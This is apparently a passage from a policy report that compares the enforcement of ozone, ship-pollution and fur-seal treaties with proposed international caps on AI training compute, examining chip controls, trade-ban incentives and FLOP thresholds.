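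The parties have had to amend the protocol partly because each substitute caused a new problem. Industry first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer. The London Amendment only required countries to report them, but in 1992 the parties agreed to control them. Industry then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires industrial countries to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 and gives developing countries until the 2040s to make cuts of 80% or 85%. Ten years after its adoption, 24 of the 198 parties had not ratified it.

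### Russia misses the deadline

Every party must report its production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals each year. The 1987 text did not settle what would happen to a party that broke the limits. Article 8 only required the first meeting of the parties to work out a procedure, which took several years to agree. Under that procedure, an Implementation Committee of ten parties from different regions considers cases that another party, the secretariat or the country itself raises, and recommends a remedy to the full meeting. The parties can then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend a country's rights under the protocol, including its right to trade in the chemicals.

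Russia was the hardest early case. In May 1995 it and several neighbours told the other parties that they could not stop producing CFCs by 1 January 1996. Russia's economy had shrunk sharply, its factories had no money for substitutes, and smugglers were already selling Russian CFCs in the West. The committee treated Russia's statement as a report of its own non-compliance. In December 1995 the parties agreed to support international aid for Russia if it supplied a detailed phase-out plan and better data. Meanwhile, they allowed it to export the chemicals only to other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the export restriction but stayed in the treaty.

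Russia was not eligible for the Multilateral Fund because it was not a developing country. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund for environmental projects, paid instead and released its money as Russia met the committee's conditions. David Victor, who studied the procedure's early years, concluded that this link to funding gave the committee much of its influence. The World Bank later arranged for a group of donor governments to pay Russian producers to close their plants. Russia stopped producing CFCs in December 2000, five years late, and in 2002 the parties noted that it was back in compliance.

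A stricter treaty body might have cut Russia off from trade in 1996. That would have punished a government that had admitted the problem, and would probably have expanded the black market. The lenient approach allowed five years of extra emissions and rewarded Russia with aid for missing its deadline, but it got the factories closed. It depended on Russia being willing to report itself and donors being willing to pay.

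### The missing CFC-11

The protocol's data come from governments, which may not know about some production or may hide it. But the gases mix through the whole atmosphere, where scientists can measure them. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. From this they calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and a worldwide ban had applied since 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still release CFC-11, but not enough to explain the rise.

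In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using a model of the winds and measurements from stations downwind in South Korea and Japan. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could place the rest with confidence, because few stations elsewhere were near enough to other likely sources. The EIA's investigators found Chinese companies illegally using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

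China took action against illegal producers, and the emissions fell quickly. By 2019 global emissions were about 52,000 tonnes a year, roughly the average for 2008–2012, after a drop of some 18,000 tonnes in a single year. The parties did not declare China in non-compliance. Publicity and outside measurement seem to have been mainly responsible for the drop, though the rise went undetected for about six years.

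The same method has exposed other gaps. KT Press reports that the HFC-23 emissions governments declare do not match the amount implied by air measurements. HFC-23 is mostly a by-product of making another refrigerant, and the Kigali Amendment requires producers to destroy it as far as practicable. The definition of production also leaves out chemicals that a factory uses up as raw material for others. Some of this raw material leaks before it reacts. The 2022 assessment found that CFCs used this way were escaping in larger amounts than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

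### Oil from ships and skins from seals

The ship-pollution treaties make it possible to compare how easily rules on behaviour and rules on equipment can be enforced. Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability on the voyage home, then pump the oily water overboard before loading again. From 1954, a series of agreements limited how much oil a ship could discharge and where. The 1973 MARPOL treaty, revised in 1978, kept discharge limits but also required large tankers to carry certain equipment, including separate tanks for seawater only.

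Ronald Mitchell compared the two kinds of rule in *Regime Design Matters* (1994). Tankers often broke the discharge limits, but by 1991 well over 90% of the tankers that needed the equipment had it. Self-interest cannot explain the difference, because separate tanks were expensive, took up cargo space and saved the owner nothing. Mitchell argued that missing tanks were much harder to hide than illegal discharges. A captain could discharge oil at night in the open sea, and a patrol aircraft that found the slick could rarely prove which ship had left it. But a shipyard had to build the tanks, an inspection company had to certify the ship, and an insurer wanted to see the certificate. Officials in any port could also check, and the treaty let them detain a ship that did not comply.

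This is unusually good evidence because the same owners faced both rules in the same years for the same purpose. A crew with separate ballast tanks could still wash out the cargo tanks at sea, but published estimates of the oil that tankers discharged in normal operation fell from about 1.1 million tonnes a year in the early 1970s to about 0.16 million in 1989, partly because the oil trade shrank in the 1980s.

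The fur seal treaty of 1911 had only four parties: the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada. The seals bred on a few islands that belonged mostly to the United States and Russia, but Canadian and Japanese crews shot them in the open sea. Many sank before the hunters could reach them, and many were nursing mothers whose pups then starved. The main American herd fell from around two million in the 1860s to a few hundred thousand at most.

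The four governments banned hunting seals at sea in the North Pacific, except by indigenous people using traditional methods, and compensated those who gave it up. The United States and Russia each agreed to give 15% of the skins they took on land to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan gave each of the others 10% of the skins from its own smaller colony. The parties also closed their ports to ships that hunted seals at sea and refused to import the skins. These measures mattered because hunters could otherwise have registered their ships in a fifth country, and because London, the centre of the sealskin trade, was in a party's territory.

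The seal herd had grown to well over a million by 1940. That year Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, complaining that the seals were eating its fish, and the treaty lapsed in 1941. It had lasted thirty years because all four parties did better from a large herd than from a dying one, a clearer shared gain than most treaties offer. The two hunting countries also received shares of the skins, which gave them a reason to wait for the herd to grow.

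### Was it the treaty or the substitutes?

One explanation for Montreal's success is that the biggest producers stood to gain. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It fought controls for years, then supported international limits in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that this was good business, because CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits and a ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes, in which DuPont expected to lead.

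The prospect of a treaty helped produce the CFC substitutes that later made the Montreal Protocol cheap. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely, and resumed it around 1986, when limits looked likely. The Stimson Center reports that industry's opposition faded once companies saw controls as inevitable. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit for what followed to the treaty's technology panel, where engineers from rival firms compared what they had tried. Many users turned out not to need a new chemical. Electronics makers, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them.

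Another explanation is national interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought it about $1.4 trillion in benefits. The estimate covers well over a century and depends heavily on the value it puts on a life, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that even large errors would leave the protocol worthwhile for the United States. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) went further, arguing that countries would have made most of the early cuts voluntarily, since many had reduced CFCs by more than the protocol then required.

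These explanations work well for rich countries before 1990 but less well for other countries. Poor countries with few old people and little skin cancer gained much less from protecting the ozone layer, and cheap, familiar chemicals appealed to them. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade bans changed this calculation. Each new member made it more expensive to stay outside the treaty, until almost no country wanted to. The effects of the bans and the fund are hard to separate, because the first export bans and the first payments came within about two years of each other. But China and India held out for money, which suggests that the threat to their trade was not enough to persuade them.

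The CFC-11 episode is the best evidence that substitutes alone were not enough to end CFC use. Chinese foam makers told the EIA's investigators that they preferred CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam than the legal alternatives. Some manufacturers were still using it a quarter of a century after DuPont had given it up, and they continued until outsiders noticed and the government acted.

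## Which features of those treaties would carry over to AI training?

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because of provisions that negotiators could reuse in a limit on AI training, such as its trade bans. It also benefited from lucky circumstances, such as the fact that scientists can measure the banned gases anywhere in the atmosphere, and only some of these circumstances would apply to AI training.

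| Feature | Ozone-depleting chemicals | AI training | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of controlled items | Eight chemicals at first | Runs above a number of FLOP, and the chips that perform them | Yes, but the list would date quickly |
| Few producers | About 15 companies | One to three companies at many steps of chipmaking | Yes, even more strongly |
| Independent physical measure | Gas concentrations in the air | Electricity and heat, which do not reveal the task | Barely |
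| Trade measures | No trade with non-parties | No chips for non-parties | For most states, but probably not for the United States and China |
| Delayed duties for poorer states | Ten years | Any delay would open a loophole | No |
| Funding for poorer states | Cost of switching to substitutes | Access to AI and help with monitoring | Yes, in another form |
| Exemptions | Essential uses, such as inhalers | Specialised models, such as medical ones | Only for models that can do little else |
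| Substitutes | Same cooling, less harm to ozone | Existing and specialised models | Only in part |

### Chips as the controlled item

A training treaty could control runs above a certain FLOP count and chips above a certain performance, which would leave officials almost as little to judge as the list of CFCs did. But developers can train more capable models with the same number of FLOP each year, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 destroys roughly as much ozone today as it did in 1987. Manufacturers can also redesign a chip to fall just below a threshold. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia made versions of two chips with slower chip-to-chip links, which it could legally sell there. The US government took a year to ban those exports too.

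Producers would be easier to control than they were for CFCs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with the nuclear equipment and materials whose export governments already control. Each of those nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The relevant chips are also less than 1% of those made with the most advanced processes, so controlling them would not affect most of the electronics industry.

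CFCs leaked away, so their users had to keep buying more, but chips work for years, which would make a treaty on them harder to enforce. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile chips because each generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. That is true in a race, but a state cheating on a cap would only have to exceed the cap, and chips a few years old could do that. A treaty would therefore have to count existing chips as well as control new ones.

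### No gas in the air

Scientists detected illegal production of CFC-11 without needing any government's permission, because the gas crossed borders. They have since detected a rise between 2017 and 2021 in emissions of HCFC-141b, another controlled chemical, as Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman note in a presentation on the Montreal Protocol and trade agreements. A training run releases no such substance, but it uses a great deal of electricity. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI says that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them draw as much as a town. Outsiders could probably find such a site, but they could not tell from its electricity use whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

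The ship-pollution treaty is a better guide here than the ozone treaty. Tankers often broke its limits on discharging oil, but nearly all had the separate tanks it required, which inspectors could check. Rules on which chips a state may own and where it must keep them resemble the tank rule, while rules on what those chips may compute resemble the discharge limits. Mitchell's evidence suggests that a training treaty should rely as much as possible on hardware rules, and that its other rules would be harder to enforce.

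### Trade bans and the tipping point

According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, an environmental treaty must at once persuade states to join, make them comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Efforts to achieve one of these aims tend to weaken another. When the United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their land absorbs before they would ratify, so the treaty kept them but lost some of its effect. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem largely by banning trade with non-parties.

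A small game with invented numbers shows how such a ban can work. Suppose there are twenty identical states. Each state that limits its training makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every state, including itself, but the state loses 5 by limiting. If all twenty limit, each gains 20 and loses 5, so each is 15 better off than if none had. But a state deciding alone gains only 1 from its own limit and loses 5. It is 4 better off not limiting, whatever the others do, so no state limits. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

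Now suppose that members sell something valuable, such as advanced chips, only to one another, and that each member gains 0.5 from this trade for every other member. If *k* other states have joined, a state receives (*k* + 1) − 5 + 0.5*k* by joining and *k* by staying out. A state does better by joining when 0.5*k* exceeds 4, which means that more than eight others have joined.

| Other members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from staying out in an arms race |
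|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| 19 | 24.5 | 19 | 28.5 |

With seven other members, a state does slightly better outside the treaty (7 against 6.5), and the treaty would tend to lose the members it had. With nine, it does slightly better inside (9.5 against 9), and each state that joins makes joining more attractive to the next, until all twenty are in. The treaty therefore ends up with everyone or no one, depending on whether it passes the tipping point. Once everyone has joined, the ban hurts no one. Barrett writes that the parties to the Montreal Protocol never had to impose their ban because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members would also have gained from carrying it out, by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

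The hard part is getting the first nine members. In the game, if a treaty took effect after two ratifications, as Miotti and Wasil propose for their cap, each of the two members would be 2.5 worse off than with no treaty. If it took effect only after ten, no state would have to give anything up until joining was worthwhile. The Montreal Protocol's rule, which required eleven ratifications covering two thirds of world consumption, had much the same effect.

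Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested two voting rules in a laboratory, where groups of players voted on whether to make trade depend on contributing to a common good. Under one rule, a single vote imposed this link on everybody. Under the other, a majority as large as the tipping point had to agree. Groups made the link more often under the first rule, but then more often failed to get everyone to contribute. Players did better overall under the second rule.

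The game so far assumes that outsiders don't retaliate when they are excluded. The economist William Nordhaus made a similar assumption in 2015 when he proposed a climate "club" that would put tariffs on non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg object that no state can credibly promise not to retaliate. Suppose trade stops in both directions between members and outsiders, but outsiders keep trading with one another and gain 0.5 from each partner. The first state to join would then lose nineteen trading partners, and joining would leave a state better off only after fourteen others had joined. Retaliation is a realistic worry for AI, since China responded to American tariffs in April 2025 by restricting exports of several rare-earth metals that electronics makers need.

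### When staying out brings a lead

Producing CFCs did not make any country more powerful than its neighbours, but training advanced AI might. Suppose that a state which goes on training gains a lead worth 0.5 over each state that has stopped. If *k* other states have stopped, staying out now brings *k* + 0.5*k*. The reward for staying out then grows as fast as the reward for joining. Joining is worse by 4 at every level of membership, as the last column of the table shows, so there is no longer a tipping point. If all twenty states joined, each would get 24.5, compared with 0 under no treaty, but any one of them could get 28.5 by continuing to train while the rest stopped.

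Stronger trade measures could restore the tipping point, but only if the gains from trade grew faster with membership than the lead did. With twenty states, each member would have to gain more than about 0.71 from trade with each other member, instead of 0.5. At 0.75, joining would benefit a state only once more than sixteen others had joined, so almost all twenty would have to join together.

The version of the game that applies to AI depends on whether governments expect to control a superintelligence. If they don't, they would expect the lead to leave them worse off, and a modest trade benefit could persuade them to join the treaty. If they do, trade in chips would be a poor reason to give up the lead.

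Real states are also far from identical. Countries such as Brazil and Malaysia would gain little from a race they cannot win, and they need imported chips, so joining would be in their interest almost as soon as the United States and its chipmaking allies had joined. China makes some of its own chips, the United States designs the best ones, and each has reason to worry about the other's training runs. Trade measures could therefore bring in most of the world once those two had agreed, but they could hardly get the two to agree in the first place.

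### Two proposals built on trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To be certified, a state might have to license training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. It would also have to show that it could enforce its rules. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to those states.

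The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines but has no power to punish. National regulators impose the penalties. The American regulator, for example, can bar a failing country's airlines from flying to the United States. In the AI version, too, national officials would deal with the companies, which would reduce the risk that international inspectors passed a laboratory's secrets to its rivals.

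In a stronger version, a state could earn its certificate only by writing the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments often hope that someone else will bear the cost of punishing a treaty-breaker. Here punishment would happen by default, and states that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would take more political will to launch, and that the departure of a few large markets could set off a cascade that weakened or ended it. The same can happen in the worked game, where a treaty that grows past a tipping point can also shrink back below it.

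The import ban would face the same problem as the Montreal Protocol's abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs but containing none. A spreadsheet or a car designed with the help of an uncertified AI model would look like any other. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical products. The export ban on chips looks much more practical, because chips are physical objects that someone has to ship.

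Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies only on that export side. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its parties to export nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards, and the agreement would apply a similar rule to large quantities of the best AI chips. An International AI Agency would check whether each state regulated its developers properly, and states that failed could not import the chips. The agreement would need only five active supporters to start: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

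Belfield would build it up gradually:

- Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would report transfers of chips to a registry.
- Sellers and owners would keep a record of who was responsible for each chip, and auditors would check a random sample.
- Manufacturers would add security features, for example a way to confirm a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal.
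- The supplier countries would then withhold chips from states that refused to take part.

Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries, and methods that need fewer chips. In 2024 he expected smuggling to stay small and a fully independent Chinese supply to be years if not decades away. The American export controls are a partial test of the idea, and four years after they began, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were only six to seven months behind. Denying chips has evidently not kept a determined and wealthy state far from the frontier, although it might still do so for a smaller one. The promise of access may matter more to China than the threat of denial, and Belfield points out that his agreement, unlike the existing controls, would offer China a way to regain the chips.

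Fairness would be a harder problem than it was for ozone. Barrett asks who has the right to decide what another country ought to do and how severely to punish it, and he warns that trade sanctions supporting an unfair treaty could start a trade war. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries cut first and poor ones followed ten years later. Belfield's agreement would ban excessively risky runs, but he also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would continue to train frontier models. He expects large chip buyers without strong regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent the arrangement. A cap that also stopped American companies would be easier to defend abroad, though much harder to pass in Washington.

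Diplomats are at least familiar with such trade clauses. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, finds them in the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste as well as in the Montreal Protocol. The endangered-species treaty lets parties trade with a non-party that issues comparable permits, which is similar to the certification that Trager and colleagues propose.

### Delays, money and exemptions

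Developing countries received ten extra years to make each cut in CFCs, and *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, argues that this delay made the agreement less stable. The same delay would ruin an AI agreement. If algorithmic progress continued at a factor of three a year, the FLOP needed to train a given model would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, and a run that now occupies ten thousand H100s for twelve days would take a single H100 about two days. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but even a three-year delay would give companies time to move their training to an exempt country.

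Poorer states also need a delay less than they did in 1987, because few of them plan training runs near any of the proposed limits. They would give up the option of larger runs in the future but would not have to cut back an existing industry, so the same limit could apply to every state from the first day.

States with no large training runs could reasonably ask for help. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid factories to switch to substitutes, but these states would have almost no such costs. A fund for AI would be more useful if it paid for access to permitted models and the chips to run them. Trager and colleagues suggest that their organisation could also monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the staff, which would make joining cheap. Under the fur seal treaty, the countries that kept their hunt shared the skins with those that gave theirs up. Payments would do less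 for the states that would lose most from a training limit, the United States and China, because no other state is rich enough to compensate them.

Exemptions are riskier for AI than they were for CFCs. An exempt asthma inhaler did no harm beyond the few grams of gas it released, but a developer exempted for one very large run would own a model that it could copy, adapt and use for anything, so a single generous exemption could defeat the treaty. MIRI's exception for specialised work such as medical AI is easier to defend, if inspectors can confirm that the model does little else. National security exemptions would be the most dangerous, since companies in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models and those two governments have the strongest reason to claim such exemptions. The scheme of Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI. In 2023 they expected serious risks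 to appear there first and military agreements to take longer.

### The missing substitute

Refrigerators could keep food cold with safer gases in place of CFCs. Benefit and harm are harder to separate in AI training, because the abilities developers want are often the ones that supporters of a limit fear. A model that is better at finding software flaws, for example, helps both defenders and attackers. If developers found a substitute for large training runs that produced equally capable models, those models would be just as dangerous.

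Partial substitutes exist. Most of the drafts would leave today's models in use, and companies could keep finding new applications for them for years. Specialised models could also keep improving in fields such as drug discovery. These substitutes would reduce the economic loss, but they would not satisfy a company or military that wanted the next generation of general-purpose AI.

A treaty can also encourage inventors to find substitutes, as when the prospect of limits led DuPont to resume its research in 1986. Finke similarly hopes that safety research would advance during a pause. But DuPont's chemists already had candidates to return to, while nobody yet has a reliable design for a safe superintelligence. Barrett also thinks it mattered that Montreal's cuts were permanent, because this gave manufacturers a lasting market for the replacements. MIRI and Finke want a limit to last only until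 certain conditions are met, so AI companies would have good reason to wait with their engineers and chips ready.

### Was ozone an easy case?

Sceptics argue that the Montreal Protocol offers few lessons for harder problems. In 2024, a commenter on Tom Dlal's Effective Altruism Forum post praising the protocol called ozone an exceptionally easy problem, with few factories and ready replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the risk of skin cancer made the danger easy to explain, that scientists agreed on the cause, and that some influential states would have gained even by acting alone. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions unusually favourable, partly because the companies that made the harmful chemicals were the best placed to make their replacements.

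AI lacks most of these advantages. Researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and no government has an estimate like the American one for ozone, which put the benefits far above the costs. The industry is also much larger. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). At that rate, they would reach about $356 billion in a year, or 36 times the CFC market of about $10 billion given in Scher's talk. If Scher's figure is in 1987 dollars, adjusting for inflation lowers the ratio to about 12. The talk compares the CFC market with Nvidia's $4 trillion market value, a ratio of 400, but that value reflects all the profits investors expect Nvidia ever to make, while the CFC figure is a single year's sales.

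The Montreal Protocol eventually ended the sale of CFCs, whereas a training limit would let Nvidia go on selling chips for running existing models. But DuPont had many other products, while Nvidia earns more than nine tenths of its revenue from data centres. The protocol's Multilateral Fund looks affordable by comparison. Nvidia's data-centre sales in an average week of that quarter were more than the $5 billion the fund had collected by November 2023.

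Some replies to the sceptics are fair. Barrett writes that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight, and in the mid-1980s DuPont was still fighting controls. Another forum commenter answered that AI is concentrated too, with a handful of frontier developers in one country, so pausing them for a while would not be very hard. The commenter is right about the chips and the small number of developers, but underrates China, whose developers would need only months to catch up with an American industry that stopped alone.

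A more serious objection concerns military power. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Their claim fits the Test Ban, which left underground tests as a substitute, and the Washington Naval Treaty, which left cruisers. The United States still had a large nuclear arsenal when it renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly expanded its programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a non-proliferation regime, in which a few powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading, has the strongest precedent among multilateral options. That precedent would support something like Belfield's agreement, but not a cap on the leading powers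 themselves.

Their finding rests on a few cases, and they conclude that it is too soon to say which form of governance is most feasible for AI. Supporters of a limit can also answer that a cap would leave the great powers a substitute of sorts, because their armed forces could keep using the models they already had, and that neither side would fall behind if both stopped at the same point. This answer depends on each side being able to check the other's compliance.

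The closest thing to a counterexample is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union limited each other to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, and agreed not to develop such defences at sea, in the air or in space. A sceptic would reply that the defences of the time worked badly and that each side could rely on the threat of retaliation instead. The treaty held for thirty years, until the United States decided it wanted a missile defence and withdrew.

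## Where would the limit be set, and what would it measure?

A treaty that limits training runs needs a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues list international proposals that would start regulating training at anywhere from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold range. Domestic rules have started at the top of that range or above it. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and President Trump later revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

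The proposals also differ in how they would treat training runs above the limit. Some would ban them all, while others would only require audits. One would let the largest permitted run grow by a fixed percentage each year. Some researchers would rather limit a model's capabilities than the FLOP used to train it.

### Fixed caps and audit thresholds

Miotti and Wasil would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those that take more than 10²¹. Scher and colleagues' draft for MIRI also caps training at 10²⁴, with monitoring from 10²² and a separate cap of 10²³ on post-training. They count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and would let people keep using all of them, partly because developers have published the weights of many and cannot recall them. Miotti and Wasil would also ban the use and possession of models above their limit, which would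 shut down most of the leading chatbots.

For runs between its two thresholds, MIRI's draft works like a licensing system. Before a run starts, the developer must report the training code and the expected FLOP, and let officials examine the training data. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The Coalition Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can order a pause if its abilities or behaviour look worrying. By contrast, Article IV of the ISIA treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would let a run go ahead if the agency had neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. Requiring approval from both countries gives each a veto over the other's medium-sized runs. This would reassure two governments that distrust each other, but either could use it to hold back the other's industry.

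Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, another draft that Scholefield and colleagues review, would reserve runs above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory. Nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the threshold would trigger audits instead of a ban. Scholefield and colleagues would leave the number to the AI safety institutes, which could also add measures other than FLOP. Above the threshold, public testers with access to a model's inner workings would examine it at set intervals during development, and accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state where the developer worked would have to pause the project. Unlike Bilge, Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory.

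Setting an audit threshold somewhat too low does little damage, because the developer of a harmless model loses only time and money, whereas a cap set too low forbids the model altogether. But an audit threshold protects people only to the extent that audits can identify dangerous models, while a cap works even if nobody can tell which models are dangerous.

### MIRI's reasons for its numbers

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts by admitting that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers use scaling laws to predict from small runs how accurately a bigger model will predict text. But no formula converts that accuracy into practical abilities, such as doing AI research, and the laws hold only while the algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving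 through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

MIRI therefore put the cap well below the frontier. The cap is below the estimated training compute of two near-frontier models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and a run at the cap would cost around $1 million. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one or two years later, when 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a more capable model. It also thought the best models might already be close to some dangerous abilities, since companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices make biological or chemical weapons.

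The reasons for the lower numbers are more practical. MIRI set the monitoring threshold at 10²² so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and because models of that size had so far been harmless. The post-training ceiling of 10²³ is meant to stop developers from greatly improving existing large models.

MIRI describes its thresholds as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10²² is not enough even with methods that someone invents illegally afterwards. This reasoning supports a low cap but not 10²⁴ in particular, and a more cautious negotiator could use it to argue for 10²³. A higher cap would be easier to monitor, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

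Some treaties have set limits below existing levels, as the Washington Naval Treaty did when it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. A more common compromise is to stop further growth, which a cap at the size of the largest training run so far would do. Companies would accept this more readily than a lower cap, but it would leave no margin for better algorithms, which can make models more capable without larger runs.

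### From FLOP to chips and days

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that about half of this is useful in practice, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second and reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours.

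| Size of run (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's monitoring threshold | 7 days | 100 seconds |
| 10²³ | MIRI's ceiling on post-training | 72 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Training cap in both fixed-cap drafts | 2 years | Under 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 20 years | 28 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Largest run with a published estimate | 990 years | 58 days |

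The last row uses the largest estimate that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, had published by September 2025. The times for small runs on the big cluster are theoretical, because no developer would spread so little work over so many chips.

MIRI's draft agreement would leave at most 16 H100s unmonitored in one place. Someone with that many chips could secretly reach the monitoring threshold within a week, but would need two years to reach the cap. A company with a large data centre could pass the cap in a few hours. An annual audit would come far too late, so inspectors would have to approve the company's runs in advance and watch them continuously.

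### How a fixed cap weakens

If algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, the same model will need only 1/243 (1/3⁵) as much after five years. A company that obeyed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could then train a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, roughly half the largest published estimate for a training run.

The factor of three comes from data for 2012 to 2023, and more recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training FLOP *F* as

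*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *k* measures how much extra FLOP help and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differed in size but shared the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep *C* constant while *b* rises by 0.297, ln *F* must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. This means that *F* falls by a factor of e^1.77, which is about six.

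The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of four and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of twenty, and the full range is one to fifty. Ho and colleagues got a factor of about nine when they looked only at the models with the best methods at each date.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives still higher figures, which include post-training. For each level of ability, MIRI drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with fewer FLOP than any before them. The median slope implies that the FLOP needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average implies a factor of 60. For the following year, MIRI expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 200.

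| FLOP needed fall each year by a factor of | Worth of a run at the cap after five years | Time until a run at 10²⁴ matches one of 5 × 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 times as much | 5.7 years |
| 6 | 7,800 times | 3.5 years |
| 9 | 59,000 times | 2.8 years |
| 16 | 1 million times | 2.2 years |
| 60 | 780 million times | 1.5 years |

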